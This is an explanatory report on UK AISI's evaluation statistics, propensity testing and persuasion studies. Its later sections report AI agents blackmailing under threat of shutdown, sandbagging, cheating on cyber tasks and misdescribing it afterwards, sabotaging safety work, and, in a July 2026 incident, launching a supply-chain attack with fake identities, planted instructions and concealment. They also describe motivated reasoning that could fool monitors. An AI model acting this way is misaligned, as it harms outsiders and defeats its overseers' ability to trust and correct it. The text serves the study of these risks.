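Comparisons between models are somewhat easier. If two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package called evalstats, therefore recommends comparing models item by item and reporting the margin of error for the difference.

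### HiBayES

Real results have more layers than the example. Tasks belong to subject areas and difficulty levels, and several models may attempt them under several set-ups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's method for analysing such data all at once. The name is short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling of evaluation statistics.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a rough assumption, called a prior, about which values are plausible, and updates it with the data. It ends with a probability for every possible value. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of that probability.

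For tests of agents, the core of the model is:

successes ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(p·φ, (1 − p)·φ)

logit(p) = model + difficulty + γ·effort + task

The first line treats the number of successes in *n* runs of a task like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, where *θ* is the chance of success. The second line lets *θ* vary from task to task around an expected value *p*, and *φ* sets how closely the values of *θ* cluster around *p*.

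In the third line, *p* depends on the model, the difficulty of the task, the reasoning effort the testers allow, and a term for the individual task. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so that these effects can be added. The coefficient *γ* measures how much extra reasoning effort helps, separately for each model and difficulty level.

The second line accounts for the correlation between runs. Runs with the same *p* have a correlation of 1/(1 + φ), so the correlation of 0.5 in the example corresponds to φ = 1. When φ = 1 and *p* = 0.5, most tasks have a success rate near zero or near 100%.

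The statistical model is hierarchical because its terms come from shared distributions. The task effects, for example, all come from one distribution, and the data determine how wide it is. If an AI model fails all three of its attempts at one task but does well on similar tasks, the estimate for that task will be low but above zero. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it stops a few lucky or unlucky runs from producing extreme estimates.

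Luettgau and colleagues applied the method to GAIA, a public benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. Four models attempted the tasks, with ten runs planned per task, producing 11,650 results. For two of the models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, they also varied the reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model with the Beta line fitted this pattern better than one without it.

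Extra reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones. For a tester with a limited budget, high effort on hard tasks would therefore be worth paying for with o3-mini but perhaps not with o1.

The researchers also compared their model with a simpler one that left out reasoning effort, and the simpler one fitted worse. But it left out the Beta line too, so its worse fit doesn't prove that effort matters. The estimates of *γ* are better evidence.

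HiBayES makes less difference when data are plentiful. The researchers also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on thousands of coding and reading questions. Conventional t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, found the same differences as the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model mainly gave a clearer picture of how large each difference was.

One of the paper's rules for interpreting results is unreliable. Under this rule, two models perform equally well if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose testers ran one model so few times that its interval was 10% to 90%, while another's was 45% to 55%. The models would count as equivalent, even though the testers know almost nothing about how well the first one performs. The institute's later statistical papers use a sounder rule. Researchers decide beforehand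 what range of differences would be unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that range.

There is also disagreement about how much data an evaluation needs. Luettgau and colleagues say HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Partial pooling helps when there is related data to draw on. With only a handful of results and no related data, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior, so readers should ask how the estimate would change under a different one.

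The uncertainty matters most near a threshold. AI companies' safety policies may require action once a model passes a certain score. If the threshold were 25% and a model scored 30% on the 30-task test above, the standard error would be about 6 points, so the true rate could easily be above or below the threshold. A statistical method can give the probability that the true rate is above it, but someone still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

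### Testing the graders

Simple software can check whether a model has found a hidden piece of text, but it can't judge a long written answer. Testers increasingly grade long answers with automatic graders, which are AI models that score other models' answers. For example, UK AISI relies on a grader to distinguish substantial answers from empty ones when it tests whether models comply with criminal requests.

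These graders have known biases. According to UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (2025), they tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, to longer answers, and to certain styles or keywords. RAND, an American research organisation, measured average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points in its study of automatic graders. The best grader in that study did about as well as a small group of human non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

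Testers usually check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with a human. But two graders can agree with a human equally often while one distorts the results more than the other. Random disagreements mostly make the results less precise, whereas disagreements that all favour one company's models can make the wrong model rank first.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, proposed a way to separate the two while evaluating the models themselves. In their simplest example, a human expert and an automatic grader each mark the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The statistical model assumes that each answer has a position on a hidden continuous scale, with cutpoints that divide the scale into the ten marks:

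logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − (β₀ + β₁X)

Here *c_j* is the cutpoint above mark *j*, and *X* is +1 for the automatic grader and −1 for the human. The difference between the graders is therefore 2β₁. If it were −0.5, an answer with a 50% chance of getting 8 or more from the human would have about a 38% chance of getting 8 or more from the automatic grader.

Researchers can then add terms for other possible influences. A term for the model that wrote the answer shows which model is better. A term that combines the grader and the model shows whether the grader favours particular models, and a term for length shows whether the grader rewards long answers. A grader that favours models from its own family distorts a comparison between two models, but one that is equally strict with every model hardly affects the comparison, though it could keep both models below a safety threshold.

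All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method would detect a bias but not how biased the institute's own graders are. The method measures how far a grader departs from human marks, which can also be wrong. It also needs a sample of human marks for each new kind of task, because a grader that is fair on history essays may be biased on malware.

### Reading what the agent did

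A correct grade doesn't show why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that failed may have lacked the skill, refused the task, run out of tokens or met a broken tool. Only a failure from lack of skill is evidence that the model can't do the task. Testers therefore read transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did.

In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 92% if testers count the run that ended in an infrastructure fault as a failure, and 100% if they leave it out.

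Agents' transcripts can be too long for people to read in full. In October 2025 UK AISI explained why it analyses them and published an early case study. In early 2026 it set out a step-by-step procedure for analysing them with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. Transect, which followed in October 2026, helps evaluators trace an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look, and check their interpretation against the original record.

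That last function is important because summaries can be wrong, especially when an AI model writes them. A model that reads transcripts is a kind of automatic grader and can have the same biases. An evaluator who reads only the summary cannot detect these errors.

Transcript analysis can also introduce bias. If testers check failures and throw out those with technical causes, but accept every success, the score can only go up. They need to examine successes just as carefully, since an agent may have reached the goal through a fault in the test or by cheating.

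### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Comparisons between models are misleading when elicitation is uneven, because testers will have better prompts and tools for a model they have worked with for months than for one they received a week before its release.

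UK AISI has a separate team, called Capabilities Post-Training, that tries to elicit the best performance from models. It tests different prompts, including ones that software improves automatically. It also builds specialised tools, such as ones for analysing compiled programs, and trains some models further on relevant tasks. In May 2025 the institute said its agent had the best result on Cybench, a public set of cyber-security tasks. This suggests its elicitation was strong by the standards of the time, but doesn't show how much better a model could have done.

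In July 2025 the institute published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, intended to make risk assessments better calibrated. An elicitation experiment runs the same model on the same tasks under different set-ups to find which changes improve its performance. The GAIA analysis was an elicitation experiment that varied reasoning effort.

The main statistical danger in such experiments is choosing the set-up with the highest score and treating that score as accurate. If testers try ten prompts that are equally good on the 30-task test, the highest-scoring one would land about three points above their true level by luck alone. Testers who keep adjusting a prompt to the same tasks can inflate its score much more. The usual remedy is to hold back some tasks and run the winning set-up on those.

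Testers can show that one elicitation set-up works better than the last, but they cannot show that it is the best possible. The institute's agenda therefore also proposes estimating how much money and expertise different people would need to reach the same performance. A method that takes a specialist team three months is less relevant to the risk from petty criminals than to the risk from a foreign intelligence service.

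### The effect of the computing budget

The simplest form of elicitation is to let an agent work longer. Two UK AISI studies in 2026 examined the effect of raising the token limit.

The first, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, was a joint study with Irregular in early 2026. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) It found that agents succeed more often on cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets, and that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A failure under a small budget may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

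The second study, *More compute, more capability*, appeared around the start of July. It reported that raising the limits changes the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

Most surprisingly, a larger token budget changes the apparent speed of progress. The slope of the trend line changes only if some models gain more than others, since helping every model by the same factor would move the line up without changing its slope. Unequal gains are plausible because a weak agent may spend extra tokens repeating the same mistake, while a stronger one uses them to try something new.

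An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an older model can complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and a model released a year later can complete tasks that take an hour. Task length has then grown by a factor of four in a year, doubling every six months. If a larger testing budget does nothing for the older model but lets the newer one complete two-hour tasks, the factor becomes eight and the doubling time falls to four months, even though the models are the same.

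UK AISI measured its trend in cyber time horizons with a token limit one-fortieth of what it allows on its cyber range The Last Ones. The trend describes progress at that limit, and progress at a higher limit could be faster or slower.

There is also no single correct budget, because the limit is an assumption about the attacker. Costs so far are low enough that a strict limit is hard to defend for serious threats. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which most criminal groups could afford many times over. A curve showing how success rises with spending would be more useful than a single score, because readers could look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

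### Deciding when to stop

Larger budgets make every run more expensive, so testers have more reason to avoid unnecessary ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced optstop, a UK AISI tool that ends a test early once the results are precise enough. It works with Inspect, the institute's testing software.

After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval for the success rate. It stops testing if the interval is narrower than a width the tester has chosen. With a width of 5 percentage points and the default credibility of 97%, the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way. The tool applies this rule both to individual items and to groups, such as one model's results on one task. A fallback rule stops the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the target.

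Stopping early is most dangerous when a model almost always fails. If a model can carry out an attack in 1% of attempts, there is about a 61% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, and the results will look precise. An attacker who can try thousands of times would still succeed. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which keeps the test running longer.

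Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Most had 200 items with ten runs of each. All the runs went ahead, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped the test. Stopping then would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the shortened tests gave scores within 2.2 percentage points of the full ones. Tests with finely graded scores could skip more runs than pass-or-fail tests, because each result carries more information.

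The savings look less dramatic in light of the earlier formula, because repeating each question ten times is wasteful when runs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, running each of 200 questions once instead of ten times would save 90% of the work and raise the standard error from 2.6 to 3.5 points. Pilditch accepts that the savings would be smaller for tests that use fewer runs to begin with.

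The fallback rule also seems to end more tests than the precision target would lead one to expect. At a success rate near 50%, even 1,980 fully independent results would give a 97% interval about 4.9 points wide, and the tool removed at least 59% of the runs in every pass-or-fail setting. The setting near 50% can therefore hardly have reached its 5-point target, and it probably stopped because the interval had levelled off. Anyone using optstop should check which rule ended the test before quoting its precision.

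The intervals can also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The nine settings also used only exam questions and writing tasks. None involved an agent working for hours, where stopping early would save the most money and results vary most from run to run.

### Use outside the institute

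Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the statistics, often without using the institute's tools. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a model with the same kind of Beta line fitted repeated results much better on a mathematics competition and on a test of agents. Almost a year before optstop appeared, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposed sampling until credible intervals reach a chosen width. Hierarchical analysis of AI tests is also older than HiBayES. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini models as tutors, used it because the same people had rated the systems several times.

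This agreement is good evidence that the methods are sound, but it doesn't show that many testers use them. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, hierarchical models "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice". That study used the HiBayES package to compare four ways of calculating uncertainty. Its hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from the main alternative that also accounted for the data's structure.

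Other groups have built their own tools for automatic graders. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released RAND's tool in *Judge Reliability Harness*, and evalstats can correct a grader's scores using human labels. Irregular has been an outside partner in the work on computing budgets from the start. NIST also writes its own measurement guidance.

These methods have been adopted slowly partly because they take more work. Luettgau and colleagues rate a t-test as easy to run, since it takes a single line of code, and their own method as moderately difficult. An analyst has to specify the model, choose priors and check that the calculation has reached a stable answer. The resulting margin of error is usually wider, which makes a result less exciting to announce.

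The harder problem is that all of these methods take the tasks as given. A hierarchical model can estimate how an AI model would do on other tasks of the same kind, but not whether those tasks resemble what an attacker would do. If all 30 tasks leave out human defenders, even a perfect analysis will give a precise estimate only of how the AI model performs without them. The statistics also don't show whether the AI model was trying. One that deliberately underperforms can produce consistently low scores with a narrow interval around them, and optstop would not continue testing for longer than it usually does when scores are near zero.

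## Testing whether models cheat, hold back or exceed their instructions

UK AISI's 2025 research agenda includes studying models' propensity for severely misaligned actions, which are actions sharply at odds with what people intend, such as trying to escape human control permanently. This propensity is harder to measure than a capability. Completing an attack once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a hundred runs may still behave badly in the next one, or in a situation the testers never thought of.

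As in capability tests, rare behaviour is easy to miss. A model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would have a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without any sabotage. If a company gave the same model a million tasks, it would sabotage about a thousand of them.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment in which staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on the institute's research platform. The agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place, even though staff had taken steps to prevent this. An agent that can identify its testers could behave better for them than for anyone else.

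Testers can also read too much into a model's behaviour. In July 2025 UK AISI criticised research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims people did not give it. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute's paper found that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated claims. The paper compared them to 1970s research in which excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

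In an Anthropic experiment from May 2025, researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. But the researchers had set out to produce blackmail, and whenever the model found another way to respond, they changed the scenario to rule it out. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that a shocking demonstration was a good way to show people the risks. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail when it has few other options, but it can't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

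### Detecting models that hold back

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It would undermine capability tests, because a dangerous model could get the same score as a harmless one. Methods for detecting it are hard to check, since nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is holding back. If a method detects no sandbagging, the model may not be sandbagging, or the method may not work.

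An auditing game avoids this difficulty. One team prepares a set of models, some of which hide something, and another team tries to identify them. The organisers know the answer, so they can count both the sandbagging models that a method misses and the other models that it wrongly flags. In December 2025 UK AISI published a study that used such a game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

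False positives matter a great deal if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 models sandbag, and that a method catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest models. It would flag 9 sandbaggers and 19 honest models, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be honest.

The models in auditing games hide something because researchers made them do so. A model that learned during ordinary training to hold back might do it differently, so a method that worked in the game could miss it.

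### Tests for sabotage of safety research

AI companies use their own models for research, including safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could weaken the protections on later models. UK AISI has therefore built scenarios where a model could sabotage safety research, and it records what the model does.

In November 2025 UK AISI published results for three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no instances of sabotage, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. The institute wanted to search more actively for scenarios in which models fail, while keeping them realistic. That would make rare failures easier to find but, as with the blackmail experiment, testers would learn little about how common such failures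 are, because they had searched for them.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

The results of the next sabotage tests, in April 2026, were less clear. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models had. But when UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also more likely to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. A researcher who read only the output could get a false picture of what the model had done.

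Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but did not appear to have either problem, so sabotage evidently does not rise with each new release. The details of a model's training probably matter. The institute tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

Anthropic's experience suggests that short tests can miss worrying behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute argues that companies should keep testing models before release but rely more on staged release and live monitoring.

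### Cheating on cyber tests

A model can also score well in a way that the testers did not intend. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. The term does not imply that the model intended to deceive. Cheating makes a capability score harder to interpret, and it is also evidence of propensity, because nobody prompted the models to cheat.

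The analysis used the institute's capture-the-flag tasks, which require hacking, but only of certain targets and within set rules. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and marked any action that broke these limits. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, the institute treats the measured rates of violations as lower bounds.

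The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. All five tried to cheat in some of their runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, which the institute attributed to differences in how developers train them.

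When asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought were not a reliable guide either, because models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes down, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

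Cheating makes a model's results hard to score. Counting a successful cheat as a success overstates the model's ability at the intended task, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Testers could find out by removing the shortcut and running the task again, but they may not have time before a release. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suffered significantly from cheating, according to UK AISI.

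The British institute reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. However, its reviewers can find only the kinds of cheating they know how to recognise. The analysis covers only cyber tasks, so it provides no rates for other subjects.

In one notable case, testers had set up a cyber task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

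### The July 2026 incident

Four days after the institute published that analysis, agents in another of its cyber tests began to act against people outside the institute. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. Staff had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse.

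On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. They stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July.

A review of every run found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

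| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

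The agent also sent real people files and messages meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It tried to plant instructions where other automated systems might follow them. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents built on what others had done, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh test. The zeros for the other five models are also weak evidence, because each model had only about nine runs on average. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

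UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm as a result. It pointed out that no agent had tried to attack the institute's own systems, and that none had escaped its test environment, since the internet access was deliberate. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant. For example, one member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

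### Why the agents went so far

The agents were trying to complete their task. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and less acceptable solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond their scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

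The testers had also not told the agents what was off limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute's technical report lists this as one of five possible contributing factors, along with the internet access and the disabled safeguards. UK AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Companies that hire security testers normally give them written rules on which systems they may touch, so the agents had less guidance than a human tester would get. Even without a written rule, though, few human testers would think it acceptable to invent several people to pressure a volunteer.

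It was hardest to establish whether the model understood that its targets were real. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in other tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was connected to the internet by mistake. A model in that position has some reason to think everything it encounters is fictional. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, but its first analysis found mixed evidence about what they understood.

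The institute published another study on 23 October, which The Indian Express covered in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions up to the attack. They then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

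These edits did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. When researchers asked, the model often agreed that the attack would cause harm, then went ahead with it. It justified this by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Random errors would go both ways, so the institute took the pattern as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the reasoning is biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue. Mythos 5 showed this reasoning more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

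Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. It restarted the run from a point in the transcript after the model's first attempts had failed, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The comparison is useful because all four models started from similar conditions. But the 83% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in general, since it applies only from that point in the run.

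Replays have a deeper limitation, because researchers presumably kept them away from real people. A model that suspected a replay was a simulation would therefore have been right, even though the summary indicated otherwise. UK AISI acknowledged that models might act differently if they have information suggesting they are being tested. It also cautioned that a model's written reasoning alone cannot show what drove its actions, and that it had studied only cyber tests.

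The finding is a problem for monitoring in any case, because an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a false claim that a target is simulated. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected its internal systems to flag the behaviour immediately, but also that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because of the model's invalid reasoning. A monitor that checks what an agent is doing to outside systems, whatever reasons the agent gives, would be harder to mislead this way.

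### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

Before those analyses appeared, UK AISI had studied similar conduct without exposing anyone to it. On 28 September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The October study found the same kind of conduct in GPT-6 Astra and other models across a range of similar scenarios, according to The Indian Express.

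These results make it less likely that the July incident was peculiar to one Anthropic model. They are weaker evidence that more capable models are more prone to such attacks. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may complete attacks that the older model would have to abandon. Because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, counting attempts would measure willingness more directly than counting completed attacks. The July cheating analysis counted attempts and found no link with capability.

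The simulations also gave the models an opportunity to attack, so the results don't predict how often the public version of GPT-6 Astra would attack in ordinary work. If the models recognised the simulation, they may have been less careful than they would be with real targets, although the Mythos 5 study suggests that telling a model a target is real does not always make it more careful.

### Duties to people outside the laboratory

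Neither the maintainer who turned down the malicious code nor the other people the agents contacted had agreed to take part in a government experiment. A public laboratory that studies dangerous behaviour has to protect such people, and UK AISI's account shows several points where it could have done more.

UK AISI had a warning from the cheating analysis, in which a model given an impossible task with a faulty set-up used the open internet to attack something outside that task. The institute responded by further securing its own systems, which protected it but not people elsewhere on the internet. It later admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

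Better controls were also available, since the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Nobody was watching these runs as they happened, so the activity went unnoticed for three days, until general security monitoring detected it. In a statement on this and similar incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that detecting a problem after the fact "will not be enough".

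The institute handled the aftermath better. It notified GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other people affected. It published a detailed account in which it criticised its own choices, began an audit of past evaluations, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC. UK AISI then resumed most of its evaluation work. Under the new policy, staff must justify giving an agent internet access, and they check that a task can be solved by the intended route.

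Tighter controls have a drawback, because a test that cuts an agent off from the internet may underestimate what an attacker could do with the agent. UK AISI also presented the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and it seems to have learned something that its earlier propensity tests had not shown. But even on the open internet, it could not clearly tell whether the agent knew its targets were real. The September simulation compared models without putting outsiders at risk, so it is hard to justify exposing the public for the sake of realism, at least until a simulation has been tried and proved inadequate.

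The institute now also advises others on these matters. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks are appearing earlier, while models are still in development. The institute offered to help companies develop better practices but did not seek to impose requirements.

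In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, much will depend on which organisations the rules cover. If they excluded government laboratories, UK AISI would still report its own accidents only voluntarily, as it did in August.

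## Experiments with human participants

UK AISI also runs experiments with thousands of consenting participants, because tests of a model alone cannot measure some of AI's effects. For example, an automatic grader can count the facts in a political argument, but researchers have to ask readers whether the argument changed their minds.

Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't is a poor way to find out what chatbots do, because the two groups also differ in age, education and much else. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem. A computer assigns each participant by chance to a treatment group, which uses the AI, or to a control group, which does not. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. A later difference that is too big to be luck must therefore come from the AI:

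effect = average result in the treatment group − average result in the control group

If support for a policy averages 58 out of 100 among people who have talked to a chatbot about it and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points.

The result also depends on what the control group does. A chatbot could be much more persuasive than no argument, but no more persuasive than a good human campaigner. UK AISI's studies have compared AI with no persuasion, with internet search and with skilled people.

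### What makes a chatbot persuasive

UK AISI's study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The team also included researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December.

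Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model, and rated it again. The model had instructions to argue for a set position. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

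| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| A reward model, added to open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained the reward model, a second AI model, on earlier conversations to predict what would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need to use the largest models or get past their safeguards.

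The GPT-4o comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions. It does show that two models of similar size can differ in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing power.

Personalisation made little difference, although many people fear that AI will tailor political messages to each voter. None of the three methods added more than 1 point. Instructing models to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values persuaded people less than instructing them to provide facts. Models that made more factual claims generally persuaded more people.

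With the help of AI and professional fact-checkers, the researchers rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made open-weight models slightly less accurate.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

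UK AISI's Trends Report lists model size among the factors that make models both more persuasive and less accurate. The study supports the claim about persuasion but not the one about accuracy. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. The inaccurate results came from some of the companies' newest models, which differed in training as well as size.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. However, all the participants were paid, and few voters may choose to spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

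### AI against expert persuaders

The *Science* study mostly compared AI with no persuasion at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people in four further experiments. The paper was first published as a preprint in June 2026. UK AISI funded the work, and its staff carried it out with researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

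The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
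| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

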